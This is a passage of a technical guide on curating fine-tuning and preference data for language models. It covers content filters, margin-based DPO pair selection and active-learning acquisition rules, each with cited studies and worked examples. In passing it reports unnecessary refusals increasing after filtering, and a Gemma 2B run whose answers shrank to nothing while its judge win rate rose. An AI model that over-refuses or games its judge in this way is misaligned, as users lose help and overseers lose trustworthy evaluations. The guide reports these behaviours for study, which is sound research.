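The judge performed best because bad financial advice is visible in the text, which is the best reason to start with a content filter. In a pool where harmful examples are rare, however, the same error rates would mean that most flagged examples were harmless. If 1% of 100,000 examples were harmful, the probe would flag 764 of them and about 23,400 harmless ones. Even the judge would flag almost three harmless examples for each harmful one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the harmful examples.

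Wrongly removing some examples makes the model less safe. The filter that Reddy and colleagues used on Tulu 3 removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to teach refusal, including a plain refusal of an illegal request. This may be why the safety benefit disappeared as more data was removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing a fifth of the data lowered the attack success rate to 30.3%, but with two fifths removed it was back to 39.0%, about the same as with no filter.

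### Behaviour that filtering does not remove

Rosser and Lee then tried their methods on seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B showed after fine-tuning on 25,000 ordinary examples. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of the examples was generally no better than removing examples at random, except for refusals. Phrases that tell users their feelings are valid occur in about 0.2% of the examples, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use them less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold text in the model's answers either.

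Rosser and Lee's best explanation is that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning only brought them out. Training on programming problems alone also produced many of them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, since persona vectors extracted early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the finished Olmo 3 model. Rosser and Lee trained only LoRA adapters on about 1% of the original data, so filtering the data for a full training run might work better.

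### From a flagged list to a cause

A high score shows that an example resembles the unwanted behaviour by some measure. It doesn't show that the behaviour would disappear without the example, because other examples may cause it too or the model may have learned it earlier. In the financial test, EK-FAC identified more harmful examples than the hidden-state shift did, but removing the examples it flagged left twice as much misalignment. Only retraining shows how much removal reduces the behaviour, and the result applies to the removed set as a whole, not to each example in it.

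A developer can work from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. **Filter by content.** Run a moderation classifier or judge model over prompts and answers together, so that it can distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request. Read a sample of what it flags.
2. **Screen by internal signals.** Score the remaining examples with a persona vector, probe or gradients, preferably from the model to be trained. To estimate the error rates, first plant known bad examples and known refusals in a sample of the pool.
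3. **Retrain without the flagged examples.** Train control models with the same number of examples removed at random from the same sources. Use several seeds and more than one removal size. If the behaviour falls, adding the flagged examples back should restore it. Rosser and Lee did this for refusals by adding high-scoring examples to a programming-only training set, and refusals returned.
4. **Test behaviour.** Use prompts that played no part in building the screen, and include harmless requests that the model should still answer, since Goodfire's filtering slightly increased unnecessary refusals. Compare answers to a broad sample of ordinary prompts as well. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes one change that researchers would hardly have thought to test for: preference training had made the model more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

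## Filtering preference pairs that are already labelled

Goodfire found mislabelled pairs in the Olmo data by starting from one unwanted behaviour. Developers who take over an existing preference dataset usually have no specific behaviour to start from, so they need general ways to judge whether a pair will be useful for training.

A pair can be faulty in several ways. If its label is flipped, training pushes the model towards the worse answer. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, cite an estimate that 20 to 40% of preference data is noisy. If the two answers are about equally good, the label is nearly random. If they differ only in length, the pair teaches the model to write longer answers. Some labels are correct, but for a reason the model can't yet recognise, such as a subtle mistake halfway through a proof.

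### External and implicit margins

Most filters measure how clearly one answer beats the other. The external margin uses the scores $r$ of a separate reward model. The implicit margin uses $g(y)$, the change in an answer's log-probability between a reference model and the same model after DPO:

$$m_{\text{ex}} = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad m_{\text{im}} = g(y_w) - g(y_l)$$

The implicit margin works because a DPO-trained model implies a reward for every answer. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) gives this reward as $\beta g(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt.

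Take the pair from the first section, with a detailed and a vague answer about omelettes. The numbers are invented.

| | Detailed answer (preferred) | Vague answer (rejected) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 (external) |
| Log-probability before DPO | −120.0 | −40.0 | |
| Log-probability after DPO | −115.0 | −41.5 | |
| Change | +5.0 | −1.5 | 6.5 (implicit) |

The vague answer is more probable both before and after training because it is shorter, but the DPO loss depends only on how much training changes each answer's log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair is $-\log \sigma(0.65) = 0.42$, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

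### Keeping pairs with large margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found that the two margins are only weakly correlated. Many pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external margin. But implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, so a small model can be used to calculate them. For this they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 2,000 random pairs.

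Their method, BeeS, converts each margin $m_i$ to a number between 0 and 1 and combines the results:

$$P_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{\prod_i P_i}{\prod_i P_i + \prod_i (1-P_i)}$$

Clipping replaces any margin outside the range from $L$ to $U$ with the nearer limit. The researchers set $L$ to −2 and took $U$ from the data. If $U$ is 8 for both margins, the omelette pair gets 0.60 and 0.85, which combine to 0.89. If its external margin were −1, the combined value would be 0.39. A pair with two margins of zero gets 0.06 instead of 0.5, so these values are not true probabilities. In practice the formula filters strictly, because one low margin greatly reduces the result.

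Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and trained the 3-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4 judged the results, and the table gives win rates in percent.

| Pairs used | TL;DR (summaries) | HH (helpful and harmless dialogue) | UltraFeedback (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Highest external margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
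| Most negative external margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Highest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs with strongly negative margins seriously harmed performance, while training on pairs with margins near zero was only somewhat worse than training on random pairs. Selecting pairs by each margin also failed to beat random selection on one dataset. BeeS performed best on two datasets and came within two points of the best on the third.

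In a larger test, the researchers kept 6,000 pairs, a tenth of UltraFeedback, and trained two versions of Llama 3 8B. They repeated this on a version of the dataset with answers written by Llama. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with win rates adjusted for answer length, BeeS beat random selection by 4.9 to 10.1 points and the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1. On the original UltraFeedback, the implicit margin alone came within 0.4 points of BeeS, so combining the margins mainly helps when one of them fails. With Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model tested, BeeS beat the full dataset by only 0.2 points after the length adjustment.

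The margin can grow during training even as the model's output gets worse. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.01 and trained for two epochs on high-margin pairs, the models sometimes produced garbled text. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected answers from −600 to −4,600. Both kinds of answer became far less likely, but the margin grew because the log-probability of the rejected answers fell further. A lower learning rate or stopping after one epoch prevented this.

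### Dropping pairs that are too difficult

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a difficult pair as one with a high DPO loss under a model that did not train on it. To measure this, they split the dataset in half, train a model on each half and use it to compute losses on the other. They do this three times with different splits and average each pair's losses. The six half-size runs take as much training as three passes through the dataset. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains on the easiest half of the pairs, in order of increasing difficulty.

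The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta\, m_{\text{im}})$, so a low loss is equivalent to a high implicit margin. Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues therefore recommend much the same pairs, though Gao and colleagues blame the limits of the model and Deng and colleagues blame noise in the labels.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in a similar order, whatever the random seed or training subset. In a test of three Qwen2.5 models on a small, high-quality dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs did not help either, and the researchers conclude that label noise is not the main cause. But flipping a whole group helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong. If 30% were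 wrong, flipping would raise the error rate to 70%.

When trained on UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama 3 8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The comparison doesn't include models trained on a random half of the data, and most of the baseline figures come from an earlier paper. The researchers chose the 50% cut-off using results on the same AlpacaEval prompts, and they note that their method tends to favour longer answers.

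### The case for small margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which is the opposite approach. DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\beta\, m_{\text{im}})$, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and approaches zero for large positive margins, so close pairs affect the model more.

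This argument covers only margins of zero or more. As the margin becomes more negative, the weight keeps rising towards 1, and the method ranks pairs by signed margin, so the most negative pairs come first. If their labels are flipped, the method selects the errors that mislead the model most.

All three groups trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the starting models and training settings differed, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

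| Study | Pairs kept | Selected | Random, same number | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 10% with the highest combined margins | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | 50% with the highest implicit margins | 24.9 | – | 18.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | 10% with the smallest implicit margins | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |

The evidence for large margins is stronger for DPO. Qi and colleagues' method beat random selection on all four of their datasets, but by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is about the sampling error on 805 prompts. They also tested Gao and colleagues' method and found it no better than random. However, they used it to keep only a tenth of the data, and Gao and colleagues had already found that training on too few easy pairs gives poor results.

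Pairs with strongly negative margins were very harmful in one study and apparently useful in another, and this conflict is only partly explained. The results may differ because the studies computed margins with different kinds of model. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the dataset, so a negative margin meant that a pair conflicted with the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a finished model, so a negative margin meant that a pair conflicted with what that model had already learned.

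Small margins may be more useful for training reward models, which have to tell close answers apart. Qi and colleagues found that choosing small-margin pairs beat random selection by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. On one dataset, training on the selected pairs gave 77.9% accuracy on difficult chat pairs, compared with 68.9% for the full dataset, but only 61.4% on reasoning, compared with 83.5%. Length explains some of the gain on that dataset, since keeping the longest pairs gave a little over a quarter of it.

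### Clear gaps between weak answers

A margin filter looks at the difference between two answers and ignores how good either one is. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether the difference is enough. In their simplest experiment, the measure of quality was the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings before training:

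| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT taught the model to imitate the answers, while DPO pushed it further in the direction in which the chosen answer differed from the rejected one. Pairs whose answers did not differ had almost no effect.

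Geng and colleagues then rebuilt the preference data for Tulu 3 without a strong model. For every prompt, they used an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as the preferred one and an answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected one. Training on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling, produced an average of 63.0.

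Many labels in this dataset were doubtful, because the smaller model sometimes wrote the better answer. GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of them, but relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, no better than before. A mathematical result in the same paper helps explain this. Training a simple classifier (the student) to prefer the labels of one weak teacher over those of a weaker one moves it in the direction of the difference between the two teachers. On average, that direction leads towards the correct answer even if many individual labels are wrong. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve it once the data have more than 2,000 dimensions.

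The researchers paired Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations to see how large a quality gap is necessary. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. This fits the finding that models learn little from pairs with a gap near zero, but it suggests that a dataset needs a large enough average gap, not the largest possible one.

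The exceptions were pairs that preferred answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen to those from the 32- or 14-billion one, which made the model worse. Both answers were far better than the model's own, and the probability of both fell during training, as in the runs with a very small $\beta$. No margin filter will detect this, so developers should also track the probability of the preferred answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairing a large and a small Qwen model works well only for DPO, and collects high-gap pairs actively instead.

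### Contested and rare preferences

Some pairs have small margins because people disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the true difference in scores is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Even with a perfect reward model, keeping only pairs with an external margin above 2 would remove every pair on which fewer than 88% of people agree.

A looser filter can also distort the result. Suppose 100 people label the same pair, and 70 prefer A. The 30 labels for B have a margin of −0.85 and look like errors. If a filter drops them, the remaining labels are unanimous, and the fitted difference in scores keeps growing until regularisation or the end of training stops it. Deng and colleagues justify their method by arguing that random errors shrink the estimated differences towards zero and that selecting large margins inflates them again. If the disagreement is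 real, this inflation makes the model too certain of the majority's view. Average win rates can't measure this overconfidence, since a judge model usually gives one verdict per prompt.

Where several people have labelled a pair, a developer can keep the share $q$ who preferred the first answer and train with

$$-q \log \sigma(\beta\, m_{\text{im}}) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta\, m_{\text{im}})$$

This loss is lowest when the model's preference probability equals $q$. The loss needs a separate $q$ for each pair. When Gao and colleagues tried a similar loss that treated every label as 60% certain, results barely changed.

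Filtering can also weaken rare skills. Mathematics pairs are often difficult, so Selective DPO removed many of them. Mistral 7B solved 30.4% of GSM8K problems after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Keeping the easiest 60% raised the score to 28.6%. Setting a separate cut-off for each subject would protect rare skills more directly.

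### Curating data for reward models

Filtering with a reward model assumes that the model is good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model Deng and colleagues used for external margins scored 93.1% on RewardBench but only 62.2% on a benchmark of real human preferences. Across 31 open reward models, higher RewardBench scores did not reliably mean better results on newer tests.

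Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public preference pairs and reduced them to 26 million in two stages. The first stage went through eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. People label a small "gold" set. They may search the web or have a language model run code, but they make the final judgement. Each pair also has tags for its subject, how objective the choice is and how controversial, and the labelling instructions depend on these tags.
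2. Language models label a larger "silver" set, which trains a reward model.
3. The developers test the reward model on the gold set and look for unlabelled pairs that resemble its mistakes. If it gives the correct preference a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieve $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a correct prediction with $p = 0.7$ brings in three.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The developers combine their votes and start the next round.

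The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Pairs keep their existing labels if the reward model assigns those labels high confidence, and language models recheck only the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, also helps decide which pairs to keep.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The new model scored 70.6 on the human preference benchmark. Newer base models and a larger dataset contributed to these gains, but Liu and colleagues report that separate tests confirmed that the curation itself also helped.

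Developers can use influence functions to prune such data without a trusted reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA as a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They estimated each pair's effect on the loss for 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained. Removing 10% raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful reduced it to about 56%. To save computation, the researchers left out the original posts, so the reward model had no basis for scoring a summary's accuracy.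 For most developers, the result is too small and too artificial to justify the computation that influence functions require.

### A filtering procedure

1. **Audit a sample.** Have three people label 200 random pairs without seeing the existing labels, with the answers in random order. Let them record ties and say when the only difference is length. A two-to-one split suggests a contested pair, while three votes against the existing label suggest a flip. If 20% of the sample have flipped labels, the true rate is probably between 14 and 26%.
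2. **Remove duplicates.** Keep one copy of each repeated pair. If copies have opposite labels, send the pair for relabelling or record the share of votes for each answer.
3. **Remove pairs that differ only in length.** A longer answer is often better for good reasons, so don't use a length ratio alone. Have a judge model list what the longer answer adds, and drop the pair if it adds nothing. Compare how often the longer answer wins in the dataset and in the audit. A much higher rate in the dataset points to a bias in its labels.
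4. **Compute and plot both margins.** Use a reward model that did not help to create the labels. For the implicit margin, train a small model on each half of the data and score the other half, because a model may have memorised the labels it trained on. Plot each subject separately.
5. **Relabel suspected flips.** Start with pairs where both margins are strongly negative, and don't reverse the labels automatically. If 20% of labels are wrong and a reward model is right about 80% of pairs, only half of the pairs with negative margins will have wrong labels, assuming the errors are independent. Work up from the lowest margins in batches, and stop when a batch has no more flips than the audit found in the whole dataset.
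6. **Thin out near-ties last.** They do little harm, so drop them only to save compute. Set the cut-off within each subject, and keep contested pairs with their vote shares.
7. **Compare with random selection.** Use the same controls as for SFT data, but give the random samples the same mix of subjects as the filtered pairs. Have people who don't know which model wrote which answer compare the results on new prompts. Report answer lengths, and test mathematics and other skills with few pairs separately.

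## Choosing which pairs of answers to have labelled

A developer who has prompts and answers but no labels can choose which pairs of answers to have labelled. In active learning, the developer chooses in rounds, using what the model has learned so far to pick the next pairs. The rule for picking them is called the acquisition rule.

### The loop

1. Sample a batch of prompts.
2. Generate several answers to each, with the model in training or with a collection of other models.
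3. Score the possible pairs with the acquisition rule and pick the best. Six answers to a prompt make 15 pairs, and 30 answers make 435.
4. Buy labels for the chosen pairs from people or a judge model.
5. Update the model that does the scoring. In online DPO, where the language model keeps training on fresh answers of its own, this can be the language model itself. Otherwise it is a reward model that learns as the labels come in.
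6. Repeat until the label budget runs out.

The random baseline runs the same loop but picks pairs at random in step 3, so it needs only two answers per prompt.

### Entropy and disagreement

Entropy measures how widely a model's answers to a prompt vary. To estimate it, one samples $M$ answers and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y_m \mid x)$$

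Muldrew and colleagues proposed an early method for choosing which pairs to label for DPO in 2024. It selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a heuristic without rigorous guarantees.

High entropy shows that a prompt has many possible answers, but people may still find it easy to choose between two of them. The estimate also grows with answer length, so without a correction the rule favours prompts with long answers. Answers of 200 tokens with an average loss of 1 per token give an entropy of 200, while answers of 20 tokens with an average loss of 3 give 60.

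Disagreement among models is a more direct measure of what a label can teach. Suppose two reward models predict the chance that a labeller will prefer answer A to answer B. For one pair, both predict 0.5. For another, one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second label can help to show which model is right. Its expected value in bits is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the two predictions:

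$$h\Big(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{h(p_1)+h(p_2)}{2}, \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For the first pair, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so the label gives no information about which model to trust. For the second, it gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the two models seemed equally credible beforehand and the labeller prefers A, the first model is 90% likely to be right.

Training several full reward models would take a lot of compute, so Melikidze and colleagues train 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model. The average of their outputs is the estimated score, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Two terms added to the loss keep the standard deviation meaningful. One keeps scores near zero, because a constant difference between two networks' scores would count as uncertainty even though it doesn't affect any comparison. The other keeps each network close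 to its own random starting point, so that the networks do not all converge on the same solution. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) instead use dropout, running one model several times with different units switched off and measuring how much its predictions vary.

### D-optimal design

Optimal design is a branch of statistics concerned with which measurements will determine unknown parameters most precisely. Suppose the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features, such as a hidden state, and $\theta$ holds an unknown weight for each feature. A comparison then gives information about $\theta$ only along the difference between the two answers, $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. The information from all comparisons so far adds up to a matrix:

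$$H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

Here $p_s$ is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, and the small constant $\lambda$ makes $H$ invertible. The plausible values of $\theta$ form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions with the least information. D-optimal design chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of $H$, which minimizes the ellipsoid's volume.

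This favours directions that earlier comparisons have covered least. Suppose $H$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 9. Ignoring the factor $p_s(1-p_s)$, a comparison with $z = (1,0)$ raises the determinant to 10, while one with $z = (0,1)$ raises it to 18. The factor is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to be preferred and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance, so for the same $z$, a more predictable comparison raises the determinant less.

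D-optimal design also works well for buying labels in batches. Updating $H$ requires features and predictions but no labels, so a developer can update it after each pick and choose a whole batch before any of it is labelled. Once one of two near-duplicate pairs has been picked, the other scores lower.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design is based only on how wide the uncertainty is. So is G-optimal design, which reduces the largest uncertainty about any single comparison. Suppose the estimated difference in reward is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The first range is wider, but all of it is above zero, so the better answer is already known. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty and picks the pair with the largest result. The first pair gets −1 and the second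 gets 0.8, so the rule picks the second.

### Dueling bandits and large gaps

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best option with few poor picks. Melikidze and colleagues tested three rules from this field for choosing pairs and designed two of their own. The two new rules select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because Geng and colleagues had found that a clear difference between the answers matters more for DPO than the quality of either one.

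To see how the rules differ, suppose a prompt has four answers with estimated scores of 3.0 ± 0.5 for A, 2.8 ± 0.6 for B, 0.5 ± 2.0 for C and −1.5 ± 0.5 for D.

| Rule | What it looks for | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The widest range of possible win probabilities | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | The best answer in each of two random draws from the score ranges | A and B |
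| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | The most uncertainty left after subtracting the estimated gap | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The best answer in one random draw and the worst in another | A or B with D, 97% of the time |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that the ranges allow | A and D |

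DTS and MaxMinLCB compare the strongest answers because they are designed to find the best one. InfoMax selects C because C's quality is the most uncertain. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, favour pairs with a large gap in quality, but they can also select an uncertain answer if its range of plausible quality extends far enough.

### What the theory guarantees

Most of the theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or something close to it. Mehta and colleagues choose the prompt for which the value of the best answer is most uncertain, then compare the most promising answer with a random one. They assume that the reward is a smooth function, and that the chance of beating a random answer is also smooth and rises and falls with the reward. Then the bound on the loss in reward on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of labels,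 so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. A random string of tokens would make a pointless comparison, so the practical version for language models draws the second answer from the SFT model.

Das and colleagues consider these assumptions too restrictive, and think it wasteful to compare an answer with a randomly chosen one. They assume a linear reward with bounded features and weights, and choose the prompt and pair of answers whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome. Their bound also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

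They also construct a case in which random selection fails. All but one of $N$ prompts give information about the same direction of $\theta$, and the last gives information about a second direction. If there are far fewer labels than prompts, a random sample will probably miss the last prompt, and the model will learn to prefer the wrong answer for that prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time. The result is weaker evidence against random selection than it sounds, because it measures the loss on the worst prompt, and the model still answers the other 9,999 correctly.

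Han and colleagues measure the average result over prompts, and choose all the comparisons before buying any labels. They point out that human labels cost far more than extra answers, so they generate many answers and have only a few pairs labelled. Their criterion uses a matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much information the chosen comparisons give about each direction, and a matrix $F$, which describes how strongly each direction affects the model's output probabilities. The best set of comparisons minimises the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $F\Sigma^{-1}$.

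Suppose $F$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and a developer assigns a share $p$ of the labels to the first direction and the rest to the second. The criterion is then $9/p + 1/(1-p)$. D-optimal design splits the labels equally, which gives a value of 20. The criterion is smallest, at 16, when three quarters of the labels go to the first direction.

Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall of a DPO-trained model is at most a constant times this value divided by the number of labels. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method of learning from those comparisons can do better by more than a constant factor. The proofs assume that the model can represent the best policy, that the comparisons cover every direction, and that the DPO loss has a single lowest point. Nobody knows the best parameters in advance, so the practical version uses the starting model's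 parameters instead, and the guarantee is weaker the further these are from the best ones.

Zhao and Jun instead aim to order every pair in a pool correctly with as few labels as possible. They assume a linear reward and no exact ties. For example, a pool might have 100 pairs that each depend on a different parameter, 99 with a reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on the width of the uncertainty needs about 10,000 labels, because it spreads them almost evenly. Their greedy rule needs about 200. They also prove that the main term in the label count of their other, more complex algorithm is within a constant factor of the minimum, provided that no gap is too large.

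However, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so they would hardly notice if the model chose the worse one. A rule that is nearly optimal for ordering pairs can still use much of the labelling on differences that matter little in practice. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

### Early experiments

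The experiments in these papers favour active selection, but most are small. Mehta and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B, and their rule did better than random selection, especially later in training. They describe the results as somewhat noisy because they could repeat the runs only a few times. Das and colleagues report gains over random selection with GPT-2 and Gemma 2B.

Han and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on half of a pool of 160,800 pairs. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers more often when they had used their criterion to choose the pairs than when the pairs were arbitrary. In their simulations, comparing the answers most likely under the starting model did worse than picking pairs uniformly at random.

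Zhao and Jun trained only a linear reward model on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings, adding labels in batches of 50 and repeating the experiment 50 times. Their greedy rule was the most accurate of six methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while choosing the pairs closest to a predicted tie started slowly and caught up. This suggests first choosing pairs that cover every direction in the embedding space, then choosing close pairs once the estimates are reasonably good.

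### Label savings in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in March 2026. They collected answers to about 60,000 prompts from 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and used each rule to choose one pair per prompt. A Qwen3 judge model with 235 billion parameters rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the higher-rated one became the preferred answer. They used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The last two columns show gains in points over the starting model.

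| Rule | Rating of preferred answers | Rating of rejected answers | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 4.9 | 4.6 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 4.9 | 1.6 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
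| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no labels | 4.5 | 2.9 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, as intended, but the rejected answers were nearly as good, and training on these pairs gave worse results than training on random ones. With DPO, pairs chosen by DRTS and DeltaUCB produced more than twice the improvement of randomly selected pairs. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection and the bandit rules with 60,000. They also beat random selection in DPO on three other sets of prompts. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match training on the complete original dataset.

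There are several reasons for caution about the savings:

- More than half of DRTS's DPO lead over random selection comes from AlpacaEval 2, which a judge model grades.
- The researchers tuned the uncertainty-based rules on the same benchmarks. In a check with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were 11.4 for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still well ahead of random selection. The reward-model gains were 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as for random selection.
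- The frozen model that supplied the features came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which had already learned from millions of preference pairs. A developer in a new field may have no such model.
- The pairing of two Qwen models, which works well only for DPO, did best there without any labels.

The comparison also doesn't include a rule that picks the largest estimated gap and ignores uncertainty, so it shows that large gaps help DPO but not how much the uncertainty estimates add.

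### Random selection in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, using a rule modelled on the one from Muldrew and colleagues. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. They used three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 as judges, and ran each combination three times.

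Active selection had no consistent advantage. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences were within the spread between runs. With GPT-5 models as judges, random selection was ahead in all six combinations, by 3.4 to 18.7 points. A cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

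The clearest benefit of active selection was preventing collapse, where a model learns to satisfy the judge but loses other abilities. In one harmlessness run, Gemma 2B's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%. The table lists every combination in which average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 9 points with either method.

| Model, task and judge | Change with random selection | Change with active selection |
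|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, Beaver | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions, Skywork | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions, DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions, Skywork | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Gemma 2B, instructions, Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |

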